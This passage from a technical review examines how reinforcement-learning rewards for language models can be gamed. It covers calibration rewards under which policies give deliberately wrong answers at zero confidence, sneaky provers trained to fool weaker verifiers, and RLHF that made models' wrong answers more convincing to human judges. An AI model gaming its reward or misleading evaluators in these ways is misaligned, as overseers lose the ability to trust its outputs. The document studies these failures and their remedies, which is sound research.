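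Ding also tested a remedy based on the theory, adding a reward for keeping yes and no equally common across the batch. In the solvable model, this prevented collapse and preserved accuracy. In the Transformer, the answers stayed balanced and became confident, but accuracy still fell to chance. The answers now depended on another shared direction, which sorted the inputs into yes and no by features unrelated to the task.

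Ding's account is compatible with the finding that vote errors initially share almost no direction, because the tilt begins as sampling noise. But Wilson and colleagues describe a different danger. They expect training to fail when it returns to the same problems until their errors accumulate, and they recommend fresh and varied problems. In the dataset experiment of He and colleagues, the policy went through the 32 problems 600 times without collapsing, but it collapsed on the 16,384 problems in little more than one pass. This result favours Ding's explanation, at least for collapse. Neither Ding nor Wilson and colleagues measured a language model's updates during collapse, which would show whether the errors had come to share a direction.

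## Rewards for stating confidence accurately

Unlike training a policy on its own votes, the methods in this section check each answer against a key. They also have the policy state the probability that its answer is right, and reward it for the accuracy of that probability. The policy therefore evaluates its own answer. An external judge can reduce its error only by stating a better probability, but the policy can also do so by giving an answer that is easier to assess.

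### A wrong answer with a perfect score

The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability q and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. As a reward it carries a minus sign, so the best possible value is zero. If an answer is right with probability p, the expected reward is

−p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = −(q − p)² − p(1 − p)

The first term on the right is zero only when q equals p, so for any given answer the honest label earns the most. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule. The second term depends only on the answer and is zero if the answer is certain to be right or certain to be wrong.

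An answer that is right 60 percent of the time and stated with 60 percent confidence receives an average reward of −0.6 × 0.16 − 0.4 × 0.36 = −0.24, while a deliberately wrong answer stated with 0 percent confidence receives 0.

Suppose a policy's answers are right 60 percent of the time, but it labels them 90 percent certain. Its calibration error is 0.3, and its average reward is −0.09 − 0.24 = −0.33, where 0.09 is the squared calibration error and 0.24 is the variance of correctness (0.6 × 0.4). Lowering the label to 60 percent removes the calibration error, keeps the accuracy and raises the reward to −0.24. Giving wrong answers labelled 0 percent also removes the calibration error, and it earns a higher reward of 0 even though accuracy falls to zero. A VAE's decoder can likewise close the gap by making the posterior easy for its encoder to match.

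### A bonus for correct answers

Adding 1 to the reward when the answer is right fixes this. This bonus averages p, the probability that the answer is right, so the best expected reward becomes p − p(1 − p) = p². On average, the honest 60 percent answer now earns 0.36, the deliberate error still earns 0, and an answer that is more likely to be right can always earn more.

The same bonus doesn't repair every proper scoring rule. The logarithmic score pays log q for a right answer and log(1 − q) for a wrong one. With the bonus, an honest label earns

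p + p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p)

At 60 percent this is 0.6 − 0.306 − 0.367, or about −0.073. A deliberate error labelled 0 percent earns log 1 = 0, so it again gets a higher reward than the honest answer. Counting the Brier score twice can also undo the repair, because the best expected reward is then p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is below 0.5. The table gives the average reward for honest labels.

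| Chance of being right | Brier alone | Bonus and Brier | Bonus and double Brier | Bonus and logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (deliberate error) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | −0.21 | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.311 |
| 60% | −0.24 | 0.36 | 0.12 | −0.073 |
| 90% | −0.09 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.575 |

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, calculate the chance of being right above which an honest attempt yields a higher reward than a deliberate error. This threshold is 50 percent with the double Brier score and about 65 percent with the logarithmic score.

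Even the repaired reward gives little incentive to improve on hard questions. Raising the chance of being right from 0 to 10 percent adds only 0.01 to p², while raising it from 80 to 90 percent adds 0.17. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) points out a related weakness, which is that a right answer labelled 0 percent gets 1 − 1 = 0, the same as a wrong answer labelled 0 percent. It proposes a reward that gives at least 1 for every right answer and at most 0 for every wrong one.

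### When the bonus is large enough

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) prove that, for any answer, the expected reward with the bonus and the Brier score is highest when the stated probability equals the answer's chance of being right. They also prove that, among answers whose stated probabilities are accurate, the expected reward is highest for the one most likely to be right.

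Their proof covers any proper scoring rule and any size of bonus. The first property always holds. The second holds if, at every label p, the bonus is at least as large as the penalty for a right answer minus the penalty for a wrong one. For the Brier score, this difference is (1 − p)² − p² = 1 − 2p, which never exceeds 1, so a bonus of 1 is just large enough. For the logarithmic score, the difference is log((1 − p)/p), which grows without limit as p approaches zero, so no fixed bonus is enough.

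The double Brier score is bounded and still fails with a bonus of 1, so a bounded scoring rule doesn't guarantee safety on its own. But the logarithmic score becomes safe if the policy can't state very low probabilities. With labels of at least 1 percent, a bonus of log 99, about 4.6, would be enough.

Tan and colleagues extend the result to rewards whose bonus varies with the stated confidence. They assume that the rule is proper and that higher confidence never lowers the reward for a right answer or raises it for a wrong one. The only other condition is that a right answer must earn at least as much as a wrong one at the lowest possible confidence.

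These theorems describe which outputs receive the highest reward. They don't guarantee that training finds better answers, or that the policy can accurately estimate how likely its answers are to be right.

### Accuracy and calibration after training

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, each of which requires combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of these paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so that the policy would often have good reason to be unsure. They also trained separate policies on 15,000 mathematics problems. Each cell of the table gives accuracy, then calibration error.

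| Training and test data | Untrained | Rewarded for correctness | Bonus and Brier |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, tested on HotpotQA | 39.7%, 0.53 | 63.0%, 0.37 | 62.1%, 0.03 |
| HotpotQA, tested on six other datasets | 53.3%, 0.40 | 53.9%, 0.46 | 56.2%, 0.21 |
| Mathematics, tested on mathematics | 56.1%, 0.39 | 72.9%, 0.26 | 72.7%, 0.10 |
| Mathematics, tested on five other datasets | 47.8%, 0.45 | 52.5%, 0.49 | 50.9%, 0.25 |

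On HotpotQA, the policy rewarded only for correctness stated 90 to 100 percent confidence in nearly all its answers, while the policy trained with the Brier score used the whole range. The evaluator became less confident and its error fell, while accuracy on the training subject hardly changed. The labels really improved, because the policy didn't lower the error by giving up on the questions.

Training with the Brier score may slightly reduce accuracy. The policy with the Brier score was 0.9 points behind on HotpotQA and 0.2 behind on mathematics. When Damani and colleagues repeated the HotpotQA experiment with OLMo-2-7B and Qwen3-8B, it was 0.4 and 0.9 points behind, respectively. None of these differences is large for tests of this size, but all four are in the same direction.

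### Policies that learned to answer wrongly

The deliberate errors are optimal in theory, and researchers have also observed them in training. Damani and colleagues continued training the policy already trained for correctness on HotpotQA, this time on the Brier score alone. The policy soon gave empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0. Accuracy fell from 63 percent to zero, and the calibration error also fell to zero.

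They also built a small guessing task to test the logarithmic score. The policy is given up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and must predict the next draw or answer −1, which is always wrong. When trained with the bonus and the Brier score, it made real predictions and was right 34.4 percent of the time. At that accuracy, stating 34.4 percent confidence earns an average of about 0.12 with the Brier score but −0.30 with the logarithmic score, including the bonus in both cases. The policy trained with the logarithmic score answered −1 with zero confidence on nearly every task, and its accuracy was 0. However, the prompt for both policies allowed this answer in cases of high uncertainty.

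On HotpotQA, the logarithmic score did not cause a collapse. Accuracy was 59.5 percent, and Damani and colleagues saw no sign of deliberate errors. But their test questions came with both paragraphs needed to answer them, so errors confined to harder questions would have been difficult to see.

Tan and colleagues split their test questions by difficulty to look for such errors. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on several datasets, including a HotpotQA variant with paragraphs removed at random and DeepMath, a set of difficult math problems. The table shows accuracy.

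| Reward | HotpotQA variant, easy | Medium | Hard | DeepMath, easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 53.1% |
| Bonus and Brier | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 51.1% |
| Bonus and double Brier | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 0.0% |
| Bonus and logarithm | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| Brier alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Compared with training for correctness, the double Brier score cut accuracy by 16 percent on the easy HotpotQA questions and by 54 percent on the hard ones. The theory predicts this pattern, since a deliberate error raises the expected reward only when the chance of being right is low. The logarithmic score, which has a higher threshold, reduced accuracy more at every difficulty level. When Tan and colleagues gave the logarithmic score a small enough weight for the range of confidences they allowed, accuracy stayed close to that of correctness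 training.

The theory doesn't predict every case. On the hard questions in BigMath, another mathematics dataset, accuracy was almost the same with the double Brier score (31.9 percent) as with correctness training (32.3 percent), even though many of these questions must fall below the 50 percent threshold. Training can reinforce the zero-confidence answer only after the policy has produced it by chance, which may explain some of the variation, but Tan and colleagues don't establish when the behaviour appears. Conversely, one reward that meets all their conditions still lowered accuracy on the easy DeepMath problems to 33.1 percent.

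In these papers, the policies' "deliberately wrong" answers were mostly blanks, invalid options or "Unknown", which are less devious than the phrase can suggest. A reader may prefer "Unknown" to a guess when the policy can't answer the question. The harm is that the policies also gave such answers to questions they could have answered.

Another of Damani's policies learned from 500 written examples of uncertainty analysis before its mathematics training. On other subjects, it often found the right answer in its reasoning and then gave an unrelated number as its final answer. Damani and colleagues attribute most of this problem to a formatting habit from mathematics training, although it resembles a deliberate error. Their evidence is that adding an instruction not to put arbitrary numbers in the answer raised the policy's accuracy on those subjects from 43.8 to 49.8 percent.

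### Keeping the answer out of the reward

Another repair is to train only the stated confidence. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) has the model answer first, holds that answer fixed, and applies a logarithmic reward only to the confidence the model then states. The reward never reinforces the choice of answer, so the model isn't rewarded for choosing a worse one. In VAE terms, this is like training the encoder with the decoder frozen. On a trivia dataset, the calibration error of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model fell from 0.346 to 0.023, while accuracy stayed at 63.1 percent.

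The separation isn't complete, because the same network produces both the answer and the confidence. In *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026) trained a Mistral model with this method, and it declined to answer 34.5 percent of HotpotQA questions. They don't establish how much of this came from the training and how much from the prompt.

Damani and colleagues tried a similar approach with the Brier score, starting from the policy they had trained for correctness. Accuracy held at 62.0 percent, but the calibration error was 0.08, compared with 0.03 when they trained answers and confidence together.

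*Scaling with Confidence* (2026) instead keeps the answer in the reward and adds a penalty for wrong answers to questions the starting model always got right. The penalty targets deliberate errors.

### Agreement among samples as confidence

Yu and colleagues object to stated confidence because it can vary between responses that give the same answer. They use agreement among a policy's samples instead, as majority-vote training does, but they check every sample against an answer key. If a is the share of the other samples that agree with an answer in meaning, then

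calibration reward = a for a right answer, 1 − a for a wrong one

Right answers earn more by agreeing with each other and wrong answers by differing. Yu and colleagues show that the average over a group of samples splits exactly into two parts:

(share right) × (average agreement of right answers) + (share wrong) × (1 − average agreement of wrong answers)

Neither part directly rewards a larger share of right answers. Suppose two of eight samples are right and the other six are wrong in different ways. The average reward is 0.25 × 1/7 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.79. With a third right answer it falls to 0.73, and with eight different wrong answers it rises to 1, the same as for eight right ones. If the group is large and wrong answers never agree, the average is 1 − p(1 − p), which is the Brier reward for honestly stated confidence, plus 1. The agreement reward therefore has the same flaw as the Brier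 score alone.

Training confirmed this. When a Llama model was trained with only the calibration reward, its accuracy on HotpotQA without any paragraphs fell from 19 to about 3 percent within 2,000 examples. By the usual measure, its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones very well, though few right answers remained.

Yu and colleagues therefore add 1 for a right answer and multiply the calibration reward by a weight that rises from 0.8 to 1.2 during training. This is meant to let correctness dominate while right answers are rare and to make agreement matter more once they are common. On the Llama model, this cut the calibration error from 0.295 to 0.098. Accuracy rose to 27.0 percent, compared with 30.8 percent after training for correctness alone. Averaged over four datasets, the calibration error was 0.108, compared with 0.163 for Damani's method. But Damani's policy was trained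 with paragraphs that the test left out, which probably put it at a disadvantage.

The weight depends only on the training step, so it also rises on questions that the policy still rarely gets right. At the start, a lone right answer, meaning one that no other sample shares, earns 1, and a lone wrong answer earns 0.8. By the end, the lone right answer still earns 1, but the lone wrong answer earns 1.2. A right answer then earns more than a lone wrong one only if at least two of the other seven samples agree with it. This could account for some of the lost accuracy, though Yu and colleagues did not test it. They did test a constant weight of 1 on a Qwen model, and the calibration error was almost the same, at 0.118 compared with 0.115 for the rising weight. The rising weight therefore seems to add little to calibration, and keeping the weight at or below 1 would ensure that a lone wrong answer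 never earns more than a right one.

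## Answers trained to convince a checker or a human judge

A policy that states its own confidence can make an answer easier to assess by explaining it more clearly or by getting it wrong on purpose. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model to write solutions that a weaker model could check, and people could still judge the solutions well. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models on stand-ins for human approval, and people became worse at judging the models' answers. The models in both studies are long out of date, so the figures matter only for the comparison.

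### A large prover and a small verifier

Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI used two models from the GPT-4 family: a prover that writes solutions to grade-school mathematics problems and a verifier that scores them. In the main experiment, the prover had about 1,000 times the verifier's pretraining compute. A prompt assigns the prover either a helpful role, in which it earns reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier, or a sneaky role, in which it earns reward for wrong solutions that convince the verifier.

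In each round, the verifier first learns from an answer key to score correct solutions above wrong ones. Its training data include labelled solutions from the provers of earlier rounds, including wrong solutions that earlier verifiers scored highly. The prover then trains against the new verifier by reinforcement learning. Both models restart from their original weights in every round, so only the verifier's training data change between rounds.

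The goal is completeness and soundness, two properties from the theory of interactive proofs. Completeness means that the helpful prover's solutions are correct and the verifier accepts them. Soundness means that the verifier rejects every wrong solution that a prover of the same kind could write. Kirchner and colleagues prove that both hold exactly when the game is in an equilibrium where the verifier moves first and the prover gives its best response. The proof assumes that the prover can implement any function from problems to solutions, which no real network can. Hammond and Adam-Day (2025), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, argue that this form of the game has important theoretical limitations. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) adds that, in a real review, a person can misjudge even a prescribed check and an honest model can fail to answer a fair question.

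The reward that worked best compares several solutions to the same problem. It shifts their verifier scores so that they average zero, then pays a helpful prover as follows:

- the shifted score, if it is positive and the solution is correct
- minus the shifted score, if it is positive and the solution is wrong
- −1, if the shifted score is zero or below

Here is an example with four solutions.

| Shifted score | Solution | Reward for checkability | Reward for correctness alone |
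|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Correct | 2 | 1 |
| 0.5 | Wrong | −0.5 | 0 |
| −0.5 | Correct | −1 | 1 |
| −2 | Wrong | −1 | 0 |

A correct solution that the verifier scores as unconvincing gets a lower reward than a wrong solution that it scores as mildly convincing. This probably causes some loss of accuracy, because on a hard problem the only correct solution the prover can find may be too complicated for the verifier.

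The equilibrium proof requires every correct solution to earn a higher reward than every wrong one. Kirchner and colleagues tried a reward that meets this requirement, but training went worse. Helpful and sneaky solutions quickly took on such different styles that a very small network could tell them apart. The researchers suspect that the verifier learned to recognise the styles instead of checking the mathematics.

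### What people could judge in 45 seconds

For comparison, Kirchner and colleagues trained the same prover for correct answers alone. Its accuracy rose much further, but its solutions grew longer, worked through each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) uses a verifier to predict the answer from the question and the reasoning, and reaches the conclusion stated in its title.

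OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) tested whether solutions that are easy for a small model to check are also easy for people to check. The study collected 15,983 judgements from 75 people, who had 45 seconds to judge each solution. Each person saw a balance of correct and wrong solutions, with the training rounds in random order. People made nearly twice as many errors on the solutions from correctness training as on less optimised ones. On the helpful prover's solutions, their accuracy and speed improved from round to round until both matched the results for the starting model.

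People's error therefore ended about where it had started, and was lower only in comparison with correctness training. Nobody retrained the people, so the change must come from the solutions. The verifier itself, however, did improve. New sneaky provers trained by Kirchner and colleagues needed more steps to fool verifiers from later rounds.

The helpful prover also became more accurate, but its accuracy rose only half as much as it did with correctness training. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the final accuracies at about 60 percent for the helpful prover and about 80 percent for correctness training. The difference is called the legibility tax.

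This is the closest parallel in language models to a decoder that adapts to a simple encoder. The prover learns to write solutions that a limited evaluator can judge, but is less accurate than it could have been. The size of the verifier is analogous to the flexibility of the encoder. With a verifier as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read. A verifier with a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute made training unstable and the prover weak, so a simpler evaluator doesn't always produce simpler solutions. Kirchner and colleagues can't rule out poorly chosen settings as the cause of either result.

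### Whether the trade is worth it

A posterior that is easy to approximate is useful to a VAE's builders only if they need the approximation for something. Being able to check a solution, however, helps a person decide whether to rely on it, so checkability can be part of the true target. Its value depends on how much accuracy is lost to achieve it.

Suppose people misjudge 30 percent of the solutions from correctness training, whether right or wrong, and 15 percent of the checkable ones. (These two rates are invented, but their ratio is close to the one OpenAI reports.) With accuracies of 80 and 60 percent, the results are:

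| Solutions | Right and accepted | Wrong and accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 80% right, 30% misjudged | 56% | 6% |
| 60% right, 15% misjudged | 51% | 6% |
| 80% right, 15% misjudged | 68% | 3% |

People catch a larger share of the checkable model's errors, but it makes twice as many, so they accept just as many wrong solutions from it as from the other model. They also accept fewer right ones. At these rates, training for checkability helps only if it reduces accuracy by less.

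Two considerations make the checkable model look better than it does in this example. First, correctness training reduced people's accuracy most on problems that the model couldn't reliably solve, which is where checking matters most. Second, a user may not know how accurate a model is, or may have reason to think it is trying to deceive them. The evidence on deception is mixed. In a pilot with ten people, the sneaky prover's wrong solutions became harder to spot over the rounds. However, people judged the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the result.

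Kirchner and colleagues think they may have overestimated how much accuracy a model loses when it is trained to write solutions that are easy to check, because their prover had to use the same text to work out the answer and to justify it. They suggested training one model to solve the problem and another to turn its working into a readable proof.

### Solving first and explaining afterwards

Kim and Lee tried this in 2026. They trained a solver for correctness, then froze it. A second model, the translator, rewrote the solver's solution for a small verifier and lost reward if it changed the final answer. A sneaky translator wrote arguments for wrong answers, as in the original game. The solver and translators came from Llama-2-7B, an open-weight model from 2023, and the verifier had 1.5 billion parameters. The table shows accuracy on 1,024 grade-school problems.

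| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover–verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8 percent of the time, so the loss in accuracy almost disappeared. With the solver frozen, changing the explanation can't lower accuracy unless it also changes the answer.

The experiment doesn't show that the benefit of checkability was kept. Kim and Lee did not test the translations with people, and report only that they generally became shorter and more structured. They also point out that the model in the ordinary game had no room to reason before writing its proof, which may explain much of that game's low score.

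Wrong answers are a further difficulty because a faithful translator has to argue for them. When the solver is wrong, an above-average verifier score brings a penalty equal to its distance above the average, while a below-average score always brings a penalty of 2. With four translations per problem and scores rescaled to a standard deviation of 1, no score can be more than about 1.73 above the average. An above-average translation of a wrong answer therefore always gets a smaller penalty than a below-average one, so the reward still encourages the translator to make wrong answers somewhat convincing.

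A model may be able to produce checkable reasoning without losing accuracy. *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (2026) trained a model repeatedly on its own solutions to grade-school problems. One version kept only solutions that had the right answer and passed a set of checks on the reasoning. In the first round, these checks excluded about a third of the solutions with right answers. After five rounds, this version's accuracy on the harder MATH-500 problems had risen from 45.5 to 51.2 percent, compared with 46.2 percent when the only requirement was a right answer. The share of correct solutions that passed the checks also rose. The checks may have done no harm because they select training examples instead of pushing the model toward whatever a weak verifier accepts.

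As of 2026, the 20-point tax seems to come from the original design. But the experiments that avoided it haven't shown that people judge the resulting solutions more accurately.

### Approval that rose without correctness

Wen and colleagues studied the opposite outcome. In their reading task, a model reads a passage of about 5,000 tokens and a question with two possible answers, then picks an answer and argues for it. In their programming task, the model writes a Python program, which counts as correct if it passes all the benchmark's tests for that problem, 34 on average.

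The training rewards stood in for human judgement. In the reading task, one reward model was trained on people's ratings of such arguments, and another on general preferences between chatbot answers. In the programming task, the reward was 1 if the program passed the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with human judgements, almost as high as the correlation of 0.63 between different people's judgements.

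The researchers then had people judge outputs from before and after training, without telling them which was which. Thirty-five people with experience of reading and question-answering had three minutes for each reading question and could see the passage. Ten students who knew Python had ten minutes for each program and could run it. Both groups earned more money for correct judgements. Each task used 250 questions.

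| Task and reward | Approval | Error rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed, so the average signed error (approval minus correctness) grew by roughly the amounts in the approval column. In the first row, people ended up wrong more than half the time, partly because the study counted "unsure" as disagreeing with the model.

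The false-positive rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so they rose because its wrong answers had become more convincing, not because it got different questions wrong. Evaluators used the full three minutes on reading-comprehension questions in both conditions and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, so they hadn't become careless. Depending on the setup, between 71 and 90 percent of them made more errors when judging the trained model's answers.

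*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after a model was trained on human feedback, more than 80 percent of its responses received the evaluator's top rating, an increase of 48 percent. Four kinds of misleading language also became more common on a test about marketplace advice.

### A replication that gave the opposite result

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code behind the reading experiments. They found that the reward models never received the passage, so they had no way to tell which answer was correct. The policy received only about the first 480 tokens of the passage. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened passages, and it classified 88.6 percent of the shortened ones in the training set as missing information needed to answer.

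With the original setup and the general reward model, Chandna and colleagues reproduced the rise in reward without a rise in accuracy. Their trained policies chose the same option, A or B, about 98 percent of the time. They then gave both models the whole passage, which required switching from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, and had the policy reason before answering. With these changes, they report that accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training. When they withheld the full passage again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose.

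In a longer version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, Wen and colleagues reply that many developers have to shorten their inputs. They say they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long text. The original paper doesn't mention either choice and describes its training as standard practice.

The critique limits what we can conclude from the reading results. People did accept more wrong answers, and Chandna and colleagues did not repeat that part of the study. But during training the policy had very little opportunity to be right and got no reward for it. The results are evidence of what happens when neither the policy nor the evaluator has access to the truth, but they are a poor guide to how often ordinary training misleads people. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say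 this has happened in deployed systems trained on users' reactions.

The programming results are more reliable, although about a third of the problem descriptions were cut short and programs were limited to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. Chandna and colleagues would still be surprised if these limits explained most of the effect.

### Why people's error moved in different directions

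Both studies used an automatic evaluator rather than people to supply the reward during training. Both then tested whether the effect carried over to people, and it did. The difference must therefore come from what the training rewarded, or from the tasks and models themselves.

One possible factor is whether the policy's reward depended on the truth. Wen and colleagues tested this by training the same models on correctness alone and having people judge answers to 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness rose, approval rose slightly or fell, and false positives increased much less than under the original rewards. This is direct evidence, within one study, that the flawed reward caused most of the increase in false positives.

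But rewarding correct answers doesn't always keep them easy to judge. Kirchner's correctness training made solutions harder to judge. The difference between the tasks may explain the contrast with Wen's result. Wen's reading model chose its answer before it wrote the argument, so a reward for the answer alone had little influence on the argument. Kirchner's prover reached its answer through the solution that people had to read, and training for correctness changed that text.

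The outcome may also depend on whether the evaluator had learned from wrong but convincing answers. Kirchner and colleagues ran a version of their game without roles, in which the prover's reward was simply the verifier's score. They let the prover exploit the verifier until fewer than 20 percent of the prover's solutions were correct, then trained the next verifier on labelled examples from that run. Later verifiers generally took longer to exploit, and the prover failed to exploit some of them within 8,000 training steps. Training a verifier on convincing errors can therefore protect accuracy even when the prover's reward doesn't directly use the answer key. People, however, became no better at judging the solutions, although this result comes from the same flawed pilot as the result on sneaky solutions. It is therefore only an inference that this kind of training would have prevented the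 rise in false positives that Wen and colleagues found.

The evaluator's information probably matters as well. *When Your AIs Deceive You* shows theoretically how training on what looks good to a person can make performance appear better than it is. Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, explains Wen's results as a sudden change in the best policy. If two answers receive nearly equal rewards, a tiny change in the reward can switch which one is optimal. A reward model that isn't given the passage creates such ties because it can't score a true answer above an equally plausible false one. A slight preference for persuasive writing then determines which answer is optimal. Xu proves that a reward for keeping the policy's choices varied makes the change gradual. The KL penalty has a similar effect.

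Chandna's comparison supports the idea that information matters, but it doesn't show how much of the effect came from giving the reward model the passage, because the policy gained access to it at the same time.

A weak evaluator doesn't always lead to growing error, either. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) compares training on a standard set of program tests, which lets some wrong programs through every time, with training on a stricter set. With the standard tests, the reward that went to wrong programs stayed flat, and both policies improved. Wen's two simplest tests probably let through many more wrong programs, so the policy would have had more of them to find during training.

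## Judges retrained on the policy's own outputs

Kirchner's verifiers became harder to fool because each new one was trained on the solutions of earlier provers. Similarly, chatbot developers often collect new preferences on the latest policy's answers and retrain the reward model on them. Both the policy and the reward model then change, and a change in either can close the gap between them. For the standard KL-penalised objective, the comparison with a VAE is exact, but the roles are reversed from the earlier sections.

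### The policy as an approximate posterior

Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, recasts the pursuit of reward as inference about an event. Suppose that all scores are zero or below, and that an answer y counts as "optimal" with probability exp(r(y)/β). If the answers come from the starting policy π_ref, the event has probability Z = E_ref[exp(r/β)]. Any other policy π gives a lower bound on the logarithm of Z:

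log E_ref[exp(r/β)] = log E_π[exp(r/β) · π_ref/π]

≥ E_π[r/β + log(π_ref/π)]

= E_π[r]/β − KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The inequality holds because the logarithm of an average is never below the average of the logarithms. The last line is the KL-penalised objective divided by β. Since that objective equals β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π_opt), the gap is the KL divergence from the policy to the reweighted optimum π_opt. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) points out that this is mathematically the same proof that justifies variational inference.

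*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) applies this to language models and identifies the objective as an ELBO. The latent variable is the answer, the prior is the starting policy, the likelihood is exp(r/β) and the true posterior is the reweighted optimum. The policy in training acts as the encoder because it approximates that posterior, and the reward model acts as the decoder because it determines that posterior. In this bound, the reward model is the part that could change to suit the policy, whereas the earlier sections compared the policy to a decoder because it could change its answers to suit a limited evaluator.

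A fixed reward model can't shift to match the policy, so closing the gap is real progress on the stated objective. But it removes only one of the two failures that Korbak and colleagues distinguish, a policy that doesn't match the posterior the reward defines. The reward may still not capture what people want.

Levine shows what goes wrong when inference can change more than the policy. In a task with random outcomes, conditioning on success also changes the probabilities of those outcomes, as if the agent could control its luck. With β = 1, a gamble that pays 0 with probability 0.9 and −10 otherwise has an average payoff of −1, which is worse than a safe action that always pays −0.5. But inference values the gamble at log(0.9 + 0.1e^−10), about −0.11, and so ranks it above the safe action. Levine fixes this by freezing the outcome probabilities and letting only the policy vary. A language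 model writing an answer doesn't have this problem, because adding a token to a text has only one possible result. But its reward model must also be frozen if a smaller gap is to mean a better policy.

### Closing the gap from the reward model's side

Suppose the starting policy gives a right answer half the time and a wrong one otherwise, the right answer scores 0 and the wrong one −2, and β is 1. The table compares two ways to close the gap. In the second, the reward model raises the wrong answer's score to 0.

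| | Right answers | log Z | Bound | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | −0.57 | −1.00 | 0.43 |
| Policy moves | 88% | −0.57 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Reward model moves | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Changing the reward model raises the bound without changing the policy. The reward model ends up giving every answer the same score, which resembles posterior collapse, where the decoder doesn't use its latent variables.

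A VAE's decoder is more constrained than a reward model because its probabilities over all possible images must add up to one. It can't make every image certain, and the likelihood of real images is the true target. Nothing similar limits exp(r/β), and a higher log Z doesn't in itself mean better answers. Developers therefore fit reward models to preference labels instead of training them to raise this bound, and the training loss penalises a model that scores good and bad answers alike. The labels tie the scores to quality, so how well the scores track quality depends heavily on which answers the labels cover and who supplies them.

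### Four rounds of preference training

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) followed this process over four rounds, with a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model in place of human labellers. In each round, the latest policy generated pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, the gold model labelled them, and a new 70-million-parameter reward model was trained on the labels. A 410-million-parameter policy was then trained against that reward model for 6,000 steps.

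In the most successful version, the researchers pooled the labels from all rounds and restarted the policy from the same fine-tuned model each time. The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed with each round, and the gold score at a given KL divergence rose. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero beyond about 200 nats, but by the fourth it stayed positive. The improvements shrank with each round and mostly levelled off after the third, and some overoptimisation remained under every design.

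The evaluator's error and the further gains in quality both shrank. This differs from the VAE pattern because the policy kept its earlier gains and was better at the end than after one round. The simplest explanation is that each round had less error left to remove.

Wolf and colleagues also trained reward models on only the latest round's labels, and the results are closer to the VAE pattern. In the final round, these models had a consistently low discrepancy from the gold model on the policy's current answers, but the policies trained with them had lower gold scores than those trained with pooled labels, especially between 50 and 200 nats. A reward model can look accurate on the policy's current answers and still be worse for training.

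Pooling also gave the reward model four times as many labels by the fourth round. To separate the effect of quantity from that of variety, the researchers drew a sample from all the rounds that was no larger than one round's labels. Using this sample worked slightly better than using the latest labels alone but not as well as pooling, so most of the advantage probably came from quantity. Their discrepancy measure rescales both models' scores and compares the two distributions without matching them answer by answer. If the scores are spread symmetrically, a reward model that ranks every answer in reverse order would therefore have a discrepancy of zero.

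Retraining the evaluator did not always fix a policy that had gone wrong. When each round continued from the previous round's policy, the average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to the policy's loss of variety during long training, which limited how much it could still change. Starting each round partway between the previous round's initial and trained policies worked better, but it couldn't recover the worst runs.

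### Stable and still wrong

Wolf and colleagues connect their procedure to performative prediction, the theory of predictions that change what they predict. A reward model is performatively stable if it is the best fit to the answers of a policy trained on it, so retraining it on those answers changes nothing. They describe such a model as no longer over-optimised. This is true for the answers the policy gives, but there may be better answers that it doesn't give.

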